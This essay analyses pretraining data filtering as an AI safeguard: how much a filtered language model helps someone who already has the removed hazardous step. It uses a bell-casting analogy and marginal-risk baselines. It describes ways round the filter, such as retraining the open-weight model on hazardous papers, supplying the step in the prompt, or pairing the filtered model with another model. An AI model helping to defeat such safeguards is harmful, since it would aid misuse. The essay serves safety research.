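# How much a filtered language model helps someone who already has the hazardous step it was not taught

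## What does a filtered model still know, and what can it do with a step the user supplies?

Pretraining data filtering is a safety measure in which a developer removes documents on a hazardous subject, such as the misuse of biology, from the text a language model will be trained on. The filtered model lacks some of the knowledge a person would need to carry out a harmful procedure. It still has the rest, because most steps in such a procedure are ordinary technical work that textbooks and manuals describe. How much this remaining knowledge matters depends on the user, since someone who already has the deleted piece may want help only with the ordinary work around it.

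Much of the interest in filtering comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer who releases such a model can no longer see how people use it or take the release back. Monitoring and account bans therefore stop working at release, but a gap in the model's knowledge is part of the file people download.

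### How filtering works

Pretraining, the first and usually the most expensive stage of building a language model, adjusts the model's parameters to predict each next word in an enormous body of text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes it as the key stage in which a model gains its core knowledge, such as French grammar or the melting point of tin.

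Developers filter the data before pretraining. The simplest filter removes every document that contains enough words from a list. A more discerning filter is a classifier, a small model that scores each document for how closely it relates to the unwanted subject. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse the same tools, keyword matching more easily removes specific facts or events, while classifiers can remove abstract concepts and viewpoints but take more technical skill. The paper also states the main limit of filtering: a model can generate information that was absent from pretraining only if later training or added context provides it.

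In a developer's documentation, "filtering" can mean much less than removing hazardous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal data from the training text, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future training runs.

### A harmless example: casting a bell

Casting a bronze bell is harmless but has the same structure as a hazardous procedure. The founder first designs the profile, the curve of the wall that determines which notes the bell will sound. The founder then makes a mould from an inner core and an outer shell, with a bell-shaped gap between them. The third step is knowing the alloy recipe, roughly four parts copper to one part tin. The fourth is melting and pouring the metal, and the fifth is tuning the cold bell by shaving metal from the inside. These steps form a chain, which means that all of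 them must succeed, so even a perfect mould is useless if the founder fills it with the wrong metal.

Suppose a developer deletes every document that gives the alloy recipe. The recipe is the removed step, and the other four are the remaining steps. Ideally, the filtered model cannot give the proportions of copper and tin but can still explain how to dry a mould as well as any other model of its size. A person who already has the recipe is a holder. If the holder types the proportions into the prompt, or a search tool fetches them, the recipe is supplied in context, and the model can use it for that conversation without having learned it in training.

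A model may still answer a question when it lacks the relevant knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of small models and then asked them common health questions. One reply began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", and others were mostly coherent but entirely false. A would-be bell founder who lacks the alloy recipe might believe a fluent but wrong answer, while one who already has the recipe would recognise the mistake and carry on.

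### The "Deep Ignorance" experiment

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering on knowledge close to biological hazards. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered text and one on the same text unfiltered. Each model learned from 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with the first 500 billion from web pages and the last 50 billion from a mixture that included many scientific papers and worked instructions. Since every model processed the same amount of text, differences between them should come mainly from what the text contained.

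To build the blocklist, the researchers had another language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers that experts had marked as close to hazardous subjects. After a second round of checking, 6,178 terms remained. A document with two or more of these terms counted as suspect. The strong filter deleted every suspect document without using the classifier, removing 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. In weaker versions, the classifier reviewed suspect documents and returned the innocent-looking ones to the training data. The weak filter in the main comparison used only the blocklist on the web pages but added the classifier in the final phase, which reduced the share deleted in that phase to 4.96%. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation required for training, even in the most demanding set-up.

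O'Brien and colleagues tested for hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions. Subject experts wrote the questions to cover facts that are harmless themselves but closely related to dangerous ones, so a score is a proxy for hazardous knowledge and does not measure anyone's ability to do harm. The questions were flawed, because always picking the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone, and kept 868. They also used a second format, called cloze, in which the model never sees the four options together. They calculated how probable the model made each answer by itself and counted the most probable as its choice.

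| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy questions, multiple choice | 42.97% | 35.37% | 33.99% |
| Proxy questions, cloze | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
| General knowledge, average of four tests | 56.05% | 55.53% | 57.88% |

The strongly filtered model scored at chance in the cloze format but about 10 points above chance in multiple choice, where the unfiltered model scored 18 points above. Part of those 10 points may reflect test-taking skill, since a model given all the options can compare them. The researchers ruled out the possibility that scores dropped because filtering had left the models unused to the question format. They gave the unfiltered and weakly filtered models extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, and both gained about two points, so the gap between them remained.

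The unfiltered model was not very knowledgeable. On the same 868 questions, OLMo-2 7B, an open model of similar size, scored 58%, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 65%. The team had stopped training once its models passed 50% on the full question set, to save money for more filtering runs. So the experiment measured a drop from a modest starting score, and the effect on a leading model has to be extrapolated.

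Rathi and Radford found that filtering takes away more as models grow, across models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. This trend is the best evidence for extrapolating to larger models. When they removed individual medical tokens, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the method used in "Deep Ignorance", the fraction was about 1/30. If the trend continues, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed step would be wider for large models than for small ones. A large filtered model would still benefit from its size on everything the filter left in, including most of the remaining steps.

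### Answering with the source in hand

Everything so far concerns what a model can produce from memory. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models with the missing information in the prompt. They took the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers from the collection of near-hazardous literature and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model, write one multiple-choice question from each. The models being tested answered the questions both closed-book, with only the question, and open-book, with the abstract as well.

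When the prompt included the abstract, both the filtered and unfiltered models performed well. Filtering had removed facts from the models but not their ability to extract facts from a passage. Circuit breaking, a different safeguard, retrains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous text. Models retrained this way, by contrast, often failed the questions even when the prompt contained the answer. The researchers saw the filtered models' open-book performance as a reason to combine safeguards, although they remarked that a search tool that gives the model the answer would also give it to the user. They also saw a use for this ability, since the provider of a closed model could give trusted users access to a database of the removed knowledge.

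This part of the paper is the most relevant to someone who already has the removed step, and it supports a fairly narrow conclusion. The team wanted questions that a non-expert would find hard alone and trivial with the abstract at hand. A model that passes such a test has found the right sentence and matched it to one of four options. The equivalent for bells would be a paragraph stating that the founder used four parts copper to one part tin, followed by a question about which of four alloys the founder used, which someone who already has the recipe does not need to ask.

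The team's instructions to Claude complicate this reading, because they called for an "open-book PhD-level test" with questions that required solid background knowledge as well as the paper. If Claude followed them, some questions took more than looking up a sentence, and the filtered models' success would suggest that they could combine a supplied fact with biology they still knew. That would be closer to what someone who already has the hazardous step wants. It is hard to tell how difficult the questions were without scores from human non-experts on the same questions.

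The "Deep Ignorance" experiment tested models on isolated questions, not on guiding someone through a long procedure. Someone casting metal who already has the recipe, for example, may need to know why the last casting came out full of holes, whether the mould was damp or the metal too cool, and what to change before the next attempt. To help, a model has to diagnose the problem from an amateur's description, over many exchanges, and know the remaining steps well. The "Deep Ignorance" models had no separate training to follow instructions in conversation, and the team trained them on stretches of 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words. Such models would probably be poor at this kind of guidance with or without a filter, so the experiment could not have shown whether a capable filtered model would be good at it.

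### What a broad filter takes from the neighbouring steps

Actual filters are much less precise than the bell example assumes, where a developer can remove the alloy recipe and nothing else. On a test set that mixed scientific papers with ordinary web pages, the "Deep Ignorance" blocklist caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. Even the weak filter deleted a news item on oil prices that mentioned the pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament, and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code.

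Losing those does a model almost no harm. Losing ordinary biomedical papers, such as a review of possible causes of Crohn's disease, could matter more, and they made up much of what the filter removed from the scientific part of the data. A model would learn the routine knowledge that surrounds a hazardous step from papers like these. Without them, it is worse at the remaining steps, which makes it less useful both to someone malicious who already has the hazardous step and to an honest biologist.

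Developers still have a reason to filter broadly. Research up to the summer of 2026, as summarised in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), suggests that filtering a whole scientific domain gives a lasting safeguard but filtering a niche topic does not. This may be because models can infer knowledge from pieces scattered through their training data. Even if developers deleted every recipe for bell metal, a model might still work out the alloy from museum catalogues, scrap-metal prices and remarks about the density of old bells. Deleting all of metallurgy would prevent that, but the model would also lose most of what it knew about melting and pouring metal.

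A loss in one area of biology would barely change the general-knowledge scores in "Deep Ignorance", because they average a broad exam of school and university subjects with tests of physical common sense, passage completion and everyday situations. Rathi and Radford filtered out medicine and tested biology, a neighbouring subject, directly. Their models scored near chance on two medical exams, and the models with token-level filtering also did slightly worse in biology. Scores in more distant subjects, both in the other sciences and outside them, did not fall.

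Two studies from the autumn of 2026 differ on how far the damage from filtering spreads. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed the most medical fifth of the training text for a model of about one billion parameters and measured its loss on exam questions, which rises as the correct answer becomes less probable. Loss rose by 1.27 in medicine, 0.44 in biology and 0.03 in general subjects. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, filtered viral proteins out of the data for models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They found that performance on other proteins hardly changed, while the loss on viral ones grew with model size. The medical study is closer to the case of a language model that explains procedures. Its loss rose about a third as much in biology, the neighbouring subject,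 as in medicine, so someone who already has the removed step will probably get the weakest help with the ordinary steps closest to it.

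## Why would a filtered model be harmless to everyone?

A filtered model can be weak near the removed step and still be good at most of the ordinary work around it. There is a simple argument that this help does no harm. People who lack the removed step cannot finish the procedure, so good advice on the other steps does nothing for them, and people who have it must be capable enough to do the rest. Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

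1. Every step in the chain is necessary.
2. A person without the removed step therefore fails, whatever else the filtered model supplies.
3. A person who has the removed step could manage the remaining steps without the model.
4. Everyone either has the removed step or lacks it, so the filtered model adds little for anyone.

Someone who wants to cast a bell but lacks the alloy recipe could use a filtered model to make a fine mould, but would have no suitable metal to pour into it. A founder who has the recipe presumably knows about moulds already. If both premises are true, the model gives neither of them the help they need to make a bell. A developer could then release an open-weight model that explains every ordinary step very well, and the single gap would protect against misuse in that field without any other safeguard.

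### The footnote in "Deep Ignorance"

A footnote in "Deep Ignorance" comes close to this argument. O'Brien and colleagues had found a seemingly serious weakness in filtered models, which could use hazardous information once a prompt or a search tool supplied it. In the footnote, they say they think the model is likely to add only limited uplift when an attacker can attach a search tool to it, since the attacker could run the same searches unaided. Their baseline is a person who has the same search tool and no model.

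This is sensible, since the founder can read the alloy recipe if a search turns it up. But a model might still help the founder choose search terms or tell a good recipe from a bad one, and the researchers' wording ("likely", "limited") allows for that.

But the footnote covers only how a person obtains the removed step, not how they make the mould or pour the metal. The harmlessness argument also depends on an assumption that is not in the footnote, that anyone who has the removed step, from a search or any other source, would do the rest about as well without the model's help.

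In the next footnote, the researchers suggest giving trusted users a database of the removed knowledge. This makes sense only if people who have that knowledge get more done with the model than without it. If they do, the model would help a malicious person who already has the knowledge, just as it would help an honest biologist with access to the database, so it would not be harmless to everyone.

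Other researchers reason similarly about information in general. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an open model that repeats biology from Wikipedia, and classes this as duplicating an existing risk. Tse and colleagues likewise regard the added risk as minimal if a model only replicates what is cheap and accessible elsewhere. Neither paper is about people who already have the hazardous step. The reasoning would apply to them only if they could get equally good help with the remaining steps without the model, and a textbook chapter on moulds is less help than a tutor who can work out why a particular mould cracked.

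### Ways round the missing step

Whether a step is necessary depends on the route. A bell founder who cannot find the alloy recipe could melt down a cracked bell, which is already the right metal, or buy the alloy ready mixed. A filter removes the description of a step, but people can sometimes get the step's result without it. The missing step is necessary only if every workable route shares it, so the developer has to know all the routes to choose what to remove.

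People can also rediscover a missing step by trial and error. A metalworker who is good at melting and casting could make a dozen small samples with different proportions of copper and tin, strike each one and keep the best. The filtered model's advice on melting and casting would make each trial easier and less likely to fail for an unrelated reason. So advice on the remaining steps can sometimes help people recover the removed one, but the argument treats the two as separate.

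A person's ignorance may also be temporary. Someone who fails now without the removed step could learn it later and still have the downloaded model. They could download it in spring, practise making moulds with its help all summer, and learn the recipe in autumn. Under the argument, this person would be safely ignorant in spring and self-sufficient in autumn, although much of their skill came from the model. The same problem arises in a group if one member brings the recipe and the others rely on the model for everything else.

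Another model might supply the missing step too. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider when a company could weaken its safeguards without raising the total risk of misuse, given that a rival's equally capable model already has weaker ones. One condition is that malicious users gain nothing from using the two models together. The researchers think this is unlikely, because models have different strengths. A filtered model would be an obvious candidate for such a combination, since an older, less capable model might provide the step it wasn't taught, and the filtered model could then help with the rest.

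Putting the knowledge back into the filtered model itself is harder. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by training their models further on the collection of near-hazardous papers, for 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. Each run took around 17 hours on two high-end processors. The filtered models resisted this better than models with safeguards added after training, although the researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not very many, since an attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be the bigger obstacle. The collection's makers reported spending over $200,000 on it, its test questions and similar sets for other fields, and a collection of dangerous material might be much harder to put together.

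The need to assemble such a collection partly supports the argument. Anyone who can do so already has most of the removed knowledge, so retraining does not give that knowledge to people who lack it. The protection is weaker once someone has retrained an open-weight model, because they can post it online for everyone. O'Brien and colleagues also found that none of the defences they tested withstood further training combined with a prompt that contained the answer.

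### Does the hard step bring the easy ones with it?

Someone who knows one step doesn't necessarily know the others. A scrap-metal dealer may know the exact composition of bell metal but never have built a mould. We would need evidence to know how many such people there are in a hazardous field, but the argument holds only if they are rare or couldn't do harm even with help, and neither follows from its premises.

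The phrase "could manage" is also vague. Perhaps the dealer could learn to cast bells from library books in ten years, or in one year with a patient adviser. Uplift includes speed as well as the chance of success, so a person who could manage eventually may still gain a great deal. Other people could manage but never start, because the work looks too long and discouraging. A model that makes the remaining steps less daunting might lead them to start, and a test of whether they could do the work alone would not detect that effect.

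A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that developers choose which step to remove because it is the hardest, the one that stops nearly everybody. Having that step is therefore evidence of general ability, and a person who has it can probably manage the easier ones. For example, someone who worked out the profile of a bell from the physics of vibrating metal would surely learn how to dry clay.

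The reply is convincing for people who found the step themselves, and for steps that nobody can understand without broad training. It is much less convincing for people who were told the step, because a step can be very hard to discover and very easy to pass on. Metalworkers may have needed generations to settle on the right proportions of copper and tin, but the result fits into one sentence, and reading it takes no skill with metal. Data filtering works on text, so it is best at removing knowledge that can be passed on this way.

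Developers also probably do not choose the hardest step to remove. "Deep Ignorance" built its blocklist from papers close to hazardous subjects, so it selected material by topic and did not rank the steps of any procedure by difficulty. Some of the removed material may be difficult, and some may be easy but specific to the hazard. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that access to information might not be a major barrier to a biological attack, and that later stages might be better points for intervention. If so, most of the difficulty is in the remaining steps, and having the removed step would be only weak evidence that a person could finish. Whether a language model could help with the remaining difficulties would still be an open question.

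### Harmless compared with what?

The claim that a filtered model "adds little" is a comparison, but the harmlessness argument has no stated baseline. Comparing the filtered model with no language model at all shows how much it helps a person beyond books and web searches. Comparing it with the same model without the filter shows what the filter achieved. Comparing it with the other models that people can already use shows what its release changes. The table gives the likely difference in each case for two bell founders, assuming that the filter removed only the alloy recipe.

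| Filtered model compared with | Founder without the recipe | Founder with the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| No language model | Small, as long as the recipe stays out of reach | Possibly large, through help with moulds, melting and tuning |
| The same model, unfiltered | Large, because the unfiltered model gives the recipe | Near zero |
| Other models already available | Small, unless the founder combines it with a model that gives the recipe | Large only if it is better at the remaining steps than the other models |

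The argument goes wrong in the column for the founder with the recipe. Filtering makes almost no difference to holders, because the deleted text would have told them something they already knew, so the filter gives almost no protection against them. This difference is measured against the unfiltered model, so a value near zero is compatible with the holder getting a lot of help from both models. It would be reassuring if the baseline were no model, since the holder would then be getting no real help. Real filters also damage neighbouring knowledge, which may widen the difference a little, but only as a side effect of their imprecision.

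The main experiments in "Deep Ignorance" compared filtered models with unfiltered ones, so they measured the filter's effect. The footnote about search tools uses a person without a model as its baseline. Neither measured how well someone who already has the removed step completes the rest with and without a filtered model's help, so combining them does not give an estimate of how much the model helps that person.

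### The marginal-risk framework

A model's marginal risk is the difference between the risk with the model and the risk under some baseline. The idea is older than language models. European transport regulators use a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises an early policy brief in the debate on open-weight models, which urged people to judge open models relative to closed models or existing technology. Kapoor and colleagues then turned the recommendation into a method.

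Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six parts. The analyst first identifies the threat, including who the malicious actors are, what resources they have and how they would carry out the misuse. The analyst then describes, in order, the risk that exists without open models, society's existing defences against it, any evidence that open models add to the risk, and how easily people could defend against the added risk. The analyst finishes by stating the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues allow several baselines, including the present situation, a closed model and a hypothetical alternative. They add that an analyst who compares an open model with a closed one has to check how well the closed model's safeguards work.

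An analysis of a filtered model must name the actors it covers, because an analyst can't assess the threat from "anyone." A novice who lacks the removed step and a technician who has it start with different resources and need different help. They therefore require separate analyses, and a reassuring result for the novice doesn't apply to the technician.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biosecurity, and judged six of them incomplete. They meant that these studies were insufficient by themselves to show that open models had increased the risk, not that they were wrong. They also assessed two cases themselves. They rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, since attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the new ones as well. They rated the marginal risk from sexual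 images of real people made without their consent as considerable. Skilled users of photo-editing software had been able to fake such images for years, but open image models made it much easier for unskilled people and could be adapted to target a particular person.

The image case is a counterexample to the claim that people who already have the hazardous step could manage without the model. The harm was possible before image models came out, and anyone determined enough could have learned the software. The models still added a lot of risk because they did work that most people would have done badly or not at all. Help with the remaining steps of a longer procedure could have the same effect, although casting a bell, unlike making an image, can't be done entirely on a computer.

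Analysts often build the baseline from cases without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates every quantity in a misuse scenario as it would be if nobody used language models, based on historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement. It then estimates how much language models add. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that studies of biological and cyber risk usually compare a model's output with what people could find by searching the internet.

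The framework cannot settle whether a developer should release a model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that it does not weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen dangers. It also gives no rule for choosing a baseline, and the developer's choice can completely change the answer.

### When the baseline moves

Alaga and Chen's *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) examines the choice of baseline for measuring a model's marginal risk. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which baseline they meant. They also warned that with a post-AI baseline, each model can look safe while the combined risk from all of them becomes unacceptable.

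This can happen without dishonesty. Suppose a new model is slightly better than the last one at diagnosing failed castings. The developer compares the two, finds a small improvement and releases the new model, which then becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten successive models each add two percentage points to a holder's chance of success, each comparison shows a gain of only two points, although the total gain is twenty.

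The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, calls this "risk creep" in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, which describes how members' policies differed at the time. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risk, before taking safeguards into account. Microsoft included currently available open-weight models in its baseline, and Meta looked for outcomes that people could not already achieve with existing resources, including other companies' models. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025, and at least six of them referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models.

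One reason to let the baseline move is that if a rival has already released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, strict safeguards on a second model may burden its developer heavily and protect almost nobody. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed baseline doesn't account for changes in the threat unrelated to AI, and that developers might not be able to keep to it while others proceed less carefully. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* also says there is some value in comparing a new model with existing ones to determine what that release adds. But it warns that total risk could then grow exponentially, and for open-weight releases it rejects comparisons with a developer's previous release as a "slippery slope".

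The case for a moving baseline also assumes that malicious users would easily switch to the riskier model. Williams and colleagues doubt that they always would. Such users may not know which model is the most dangerous, or may lack the equipment to run it, and may use a well-known one instead. If so, a well-known model can add risk even though a more dangerous one is already on the internet.

*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes a blunter objection. It compares AI developers to a careless laboratory that has a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic, and dismisses marginal risk as an excuse to go on building dangerous systems. A commenter on the post imagines three developers who are each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The combined probability is 99.2%, and removing any one developer lowers it only to 96%, so each could truthfully claim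 to add about three percentage points. The objection is right that judging developers only by marginal risk is dangerous, but it does not show that marginal risk is useless. Someone deciding whether to delay one release still needs to know what the delay would prevent.

Older safety-critical industries avoid much of the problem by also setting absolute limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the American rule that failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. That limit does not change when another manufacturer's aircraft crashes. AI developers have no comparable figure for misuse. Thresholds based on what a model can do are only a rough substitute, since they leave out who is likely to use it and for what.

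Even a well-chosen baseline describes conditions only on the day of release. Tse and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with improved reasoning. If users can still get round such a model's safeguards, better reasoning makes misuse more practical, and others can weaken the safeguards further by training the model more.

How much a filtered model appears to help a holder can depend on which of the two baselines is used. Suppose several capable models already explain moulds, melting and tuning about equally well. On a post-AI baseline, one more model with the same abilities adds almost nothing for a founder who has the recipe, so its developer could accurately report a marginal risk near zero. The same founder may have gained a great deal from the new model on a pre-AI baseline, though any of the others would have helped about as much.

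## How is the uplift to a holder calculated?

Uplift is the chance of success with the model minus the chance of success under a baseline. When every step of a procedure has to succeed, each of these is the product of the chances of the separate steps. The examples here compare a bell founder who uses a filtered model with the same founder using only books and web searches. The bell-casting figures are invented to show how the arithmetic works and are not estimates for any real procedure, hazardous or not.

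### Multiplying the steps

A metalworker who has a 50% chance of making a sound mould, and then a 50% chance of pouring the metal well, has a 25% chance of completing both steps. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use the same multiplication to model cyberattacks. They point out that it is exact if each number is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier steps did. The second 50% must therefore be the chance of pouring well into a sound mould.

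Their paper also includes a real example of how hard a long chain is to complete. In one test, AI models working alone tried to break into a simulated company network, which required 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average but did not reach the end in any of its ten runs.

To separate the removed step from the others, let r be the chance that a person gets the removed step right. Let S be the product of the chances for the remaining steps without the model, and T the same product with the model's help. Then:

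- chance of success without the model = r × S
- chance of success with the filtered model = r × T
- uplift = r × (T − S)

If r is zero, the uplift is zero, however good the model's advice on everything else. The harmlessness argument uses this to cover people who lack the removed step. For any given improvement in the remaining steps, the uplift grows in proportion to r, so it is largest for holders, who certainly have the removed step (r = 1).

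The model multiplies a person's chance of success by T/S, whatever the value of r. Someone with a 2% chance of guessing the alloy recipe gets the same factor as a holder with the same skills, but only a fiftieth of the increase in that chance. A claim that a model makes someone "six times more likely to succeed" therefore means little without the starting chance of success.

The formula assumes that the filtered model leaves r unchanged, so it does not cover people who use the model's advice to rediscover the recipe by experiment.

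Analysts also have to decide how finely to divide the chain. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends splitting steps until an expert can estimate each one, and leaving out unnecessary ones. But splitting can introduce mistakes. Suppose an analyst gives the mould a 0.5 chance of being sound, then divides it into core, shell and drying and gives each of those 0.5 too. The chance of a sound mould drops to 0.125, although nothing about the founder has changed. To keep the original estimate, each part would need a chance of about 0.79.

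### Three holders of the alloy recipe

Three hypothetical people all have the recipe, so r is 1 for each, and they still have to do the other four steps: the profile, the mould, the pour and the tuning.

The beginner has a chance of 0.5 at each of these steps, and the model raises each to 0.8. The specialist already has a chance of 0.95 at each, and the model raises it to 0.97. The bookish founder has read everything about bells but is unskilled with molten metal. This founder's chance is 0.9 at the profile, the mould and the tuning, but only 0.05 at the pour. The model raises the chance to 0.98 at each of the first three and to 0.06 at the pour.

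| Holder | Chance without the model | Chance with the model | Gain | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.063 | 0.410 | 0.347 | 6.6 |
| Specialist | 0.815 | 0.885 | 0.071 | 1.09 |
| Bookish founder | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.020 | 1.5 |

The beginner gains so much because four moderate improvements multiply. Each step becomes 1.6 times as likely to succeed, so success at all four becomes about 6.6 times as likely (1.6⁴). The specialist already succeeds 81% of the time and can gain at most 19 percentage points.

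The harmlessness argument holds fairly well for the specialist. Someone who has the recipe and can do everything else gets little from the model, at least on a single attempt. The argument fails for the beginner, who has the same recipe. The bookish founder falls in between, because the model helps most with the steps the founder was already doing well. These figures are based on the assumption that practical skill limits a model's help this much in biology. Whether it does is a separate question.

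### Repeated attempts

Most people whose first bell casting failed would try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with chance p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In ten attempts, the bookish founder has a 31% chance of producing at least one good bell without the model and a 44% chance with it. That is a gain of 13 percentage points, compared with 2 for a single attempt, so a test that allowed only one attempt would have made the model look almost useless to this person.

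The model may also save time, which has to count as uplift. Suppose the founder could make ten castings in a summer alone but twenty with the model's help, because it diagnoses failures faster. The chance of at least one good bell is then 69%. If the model only doubled the number of attempts, without improving each casting, the chance would be 52%. In this example, doubling the number of attempts helps more than improving each one.

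*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* keeps the number of people who attempt an attack separate from the number of attempts each makes, partly to account for speed. Its companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), adds that a model's help with planning could raise either number. An analyst who looks only at the success rate of a single attempt would miss both effects.

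Repetition changes the factor as well as the gain. Over ten attempts, the beginner's chance of success rises from 48% to more than 99% with the model, a factor of about 2 instead of the 6.6 for a single attempt. The beginner would probably have succeeded eventually without the model, or come close, so the model mainly makes success come sooner.

This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which they often are not. Suppose that six people in a hundred have steady hands and succeed on 60% of attempts, while the other 94 can never manage the pour. The average success rate is 3.6% per attempt, so the formula predicts that 31 people will succeed at least once in ten attempts, but only about six would. If people learn from their failures, the formula errs in the other direction and underestimates success, because later attempts are better than the first. A failed attempt might also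 use up scarce materials or attract attention, which would limit the number of tries.

### Adding up everyone who tries

Suppose 1,000 people each try once to cast a bell. Of these, 940 lack the recipe, 50 are beginners who have it, and 10 are specialists who have it.

| Group | People | Successes without the model | Successes with the model | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the recipe | 940 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
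| Beginner holders | 50 | 3.1 | 20.5 | 17.4 |
| Specialist holders | 10 | 8.1 | 8.9 | 0.7 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 11.3 | 29.3 | 18.1 |

The filtered model adds about 18 successes, and about 17 of them come from the beginner holders, who are only a twentieth of the people trying. As a result, beginners replace specialists as the majority of successful founders.

If there is instead only one beginner holder, and 989 people lack the recipe, the model adds about one success in total, two-thirds of it from the specialists. The model is now a minor concern rather than a serious one, even though its effect on each kind of person hasn't changed. Two beginner holders contribute about as much added success as all ten specialists, so the result depends mostly on how many people have the removed step but are weak at the rest. That number has to come from other evidence.

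The holders' uplift is small compared with what the filter prevents. If an unfiltered model gave the recipe to all 940 people who lack it, and they did as well as the assisted beginners, about 385 more of them would succeed. The filter prevents those successes but not the 18 among holders. A developer could reasonably call that a very good filter, though 18 successes may still be too many if the procedure is dangerous enough.

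The total also depends on the zeros in the first row. If the filtered model's advice enabled 5% of the people without the recipe to work it out for themselves, 47 people would become holders and about 19 of them would succeed, slightly more than the number of successes the model adds among people who had the recipe from the start.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, does this kind of calculation for a real risk. He groups people by training and estimates the size of each group and the shares who could do the laboratory work, would get past law enforcement and other defences, and would try in a given year. His hypothetical AI system raises the share who could do the work from about 20% to 40% among people with doctorates in laboratory biology, and from about 1% to 11% among people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. The first group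 has roughly 150,000 people and the second roughly 20 million, so the system adds about 30,000 capable people with doctorates and 2 million capable people with bachelor's degrees.

Righetti estimates that fewer than one in a million of those people in any group would attempt an attack, and he assumes that the system would double that share among the less trained. His estimate of the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, though the uncertainty ranges around the two figures overlap. He groups people by training and does not separate those who have a removed step from those who lack it, so his estimates do not show how much a filtered model would add.

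The factor for one group can also differ greatly from the factor for the whole population. In the bell example, the beginner holders become 6.6 times as likely to succeed, but total successes rise only 2.6-fold because the specialists were already succeeding. Parry, Williams and colleagues found a similar gap in forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They asked biology experts and people with a record of accurate forecasts to imagine a laboratory trial in which access to language models raised novices' success rate fivefold, from 5% to 25%. The median forecast for a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose only about twofold, from 0.3% to 0.7%. The respondents presumably thought that novices' laboratory skill was one barrier among several, or that people other than novices accounted for much of the risk.

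### Does help away from the worst step matter?

Economists have applied the product rule to ordinary work. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models expected output as proportional to the product of the workers' qualities, q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ. The theory is named after the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, where one faulty component out of thousands destroyed the vehicle. A quality of 0.95 can mean that a worker has a 5% chance of ruining the product, or that the worker always lowers its value by 5%. The formula can therefore also describe a bell that is slightly out of tune but still worth most of its price.

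Improving one task is worth more when the other tasks go well, a property mathematicians call a positive cross derivative. Suppose practice raises a bell founder's chance of a successful pour by 0.1. If the other three steps each have a chance of 0.9, this adds about 7 percentage points to the chance of a finished bell. If they each have a chance of 0.5, it adds only about 1 point. Kremer uses this property to explain why firms with excellent workers will pay the most for another excellent worker. For the same reason, help with the remaining steps is worth most to someone who already has the step the model was not taught.

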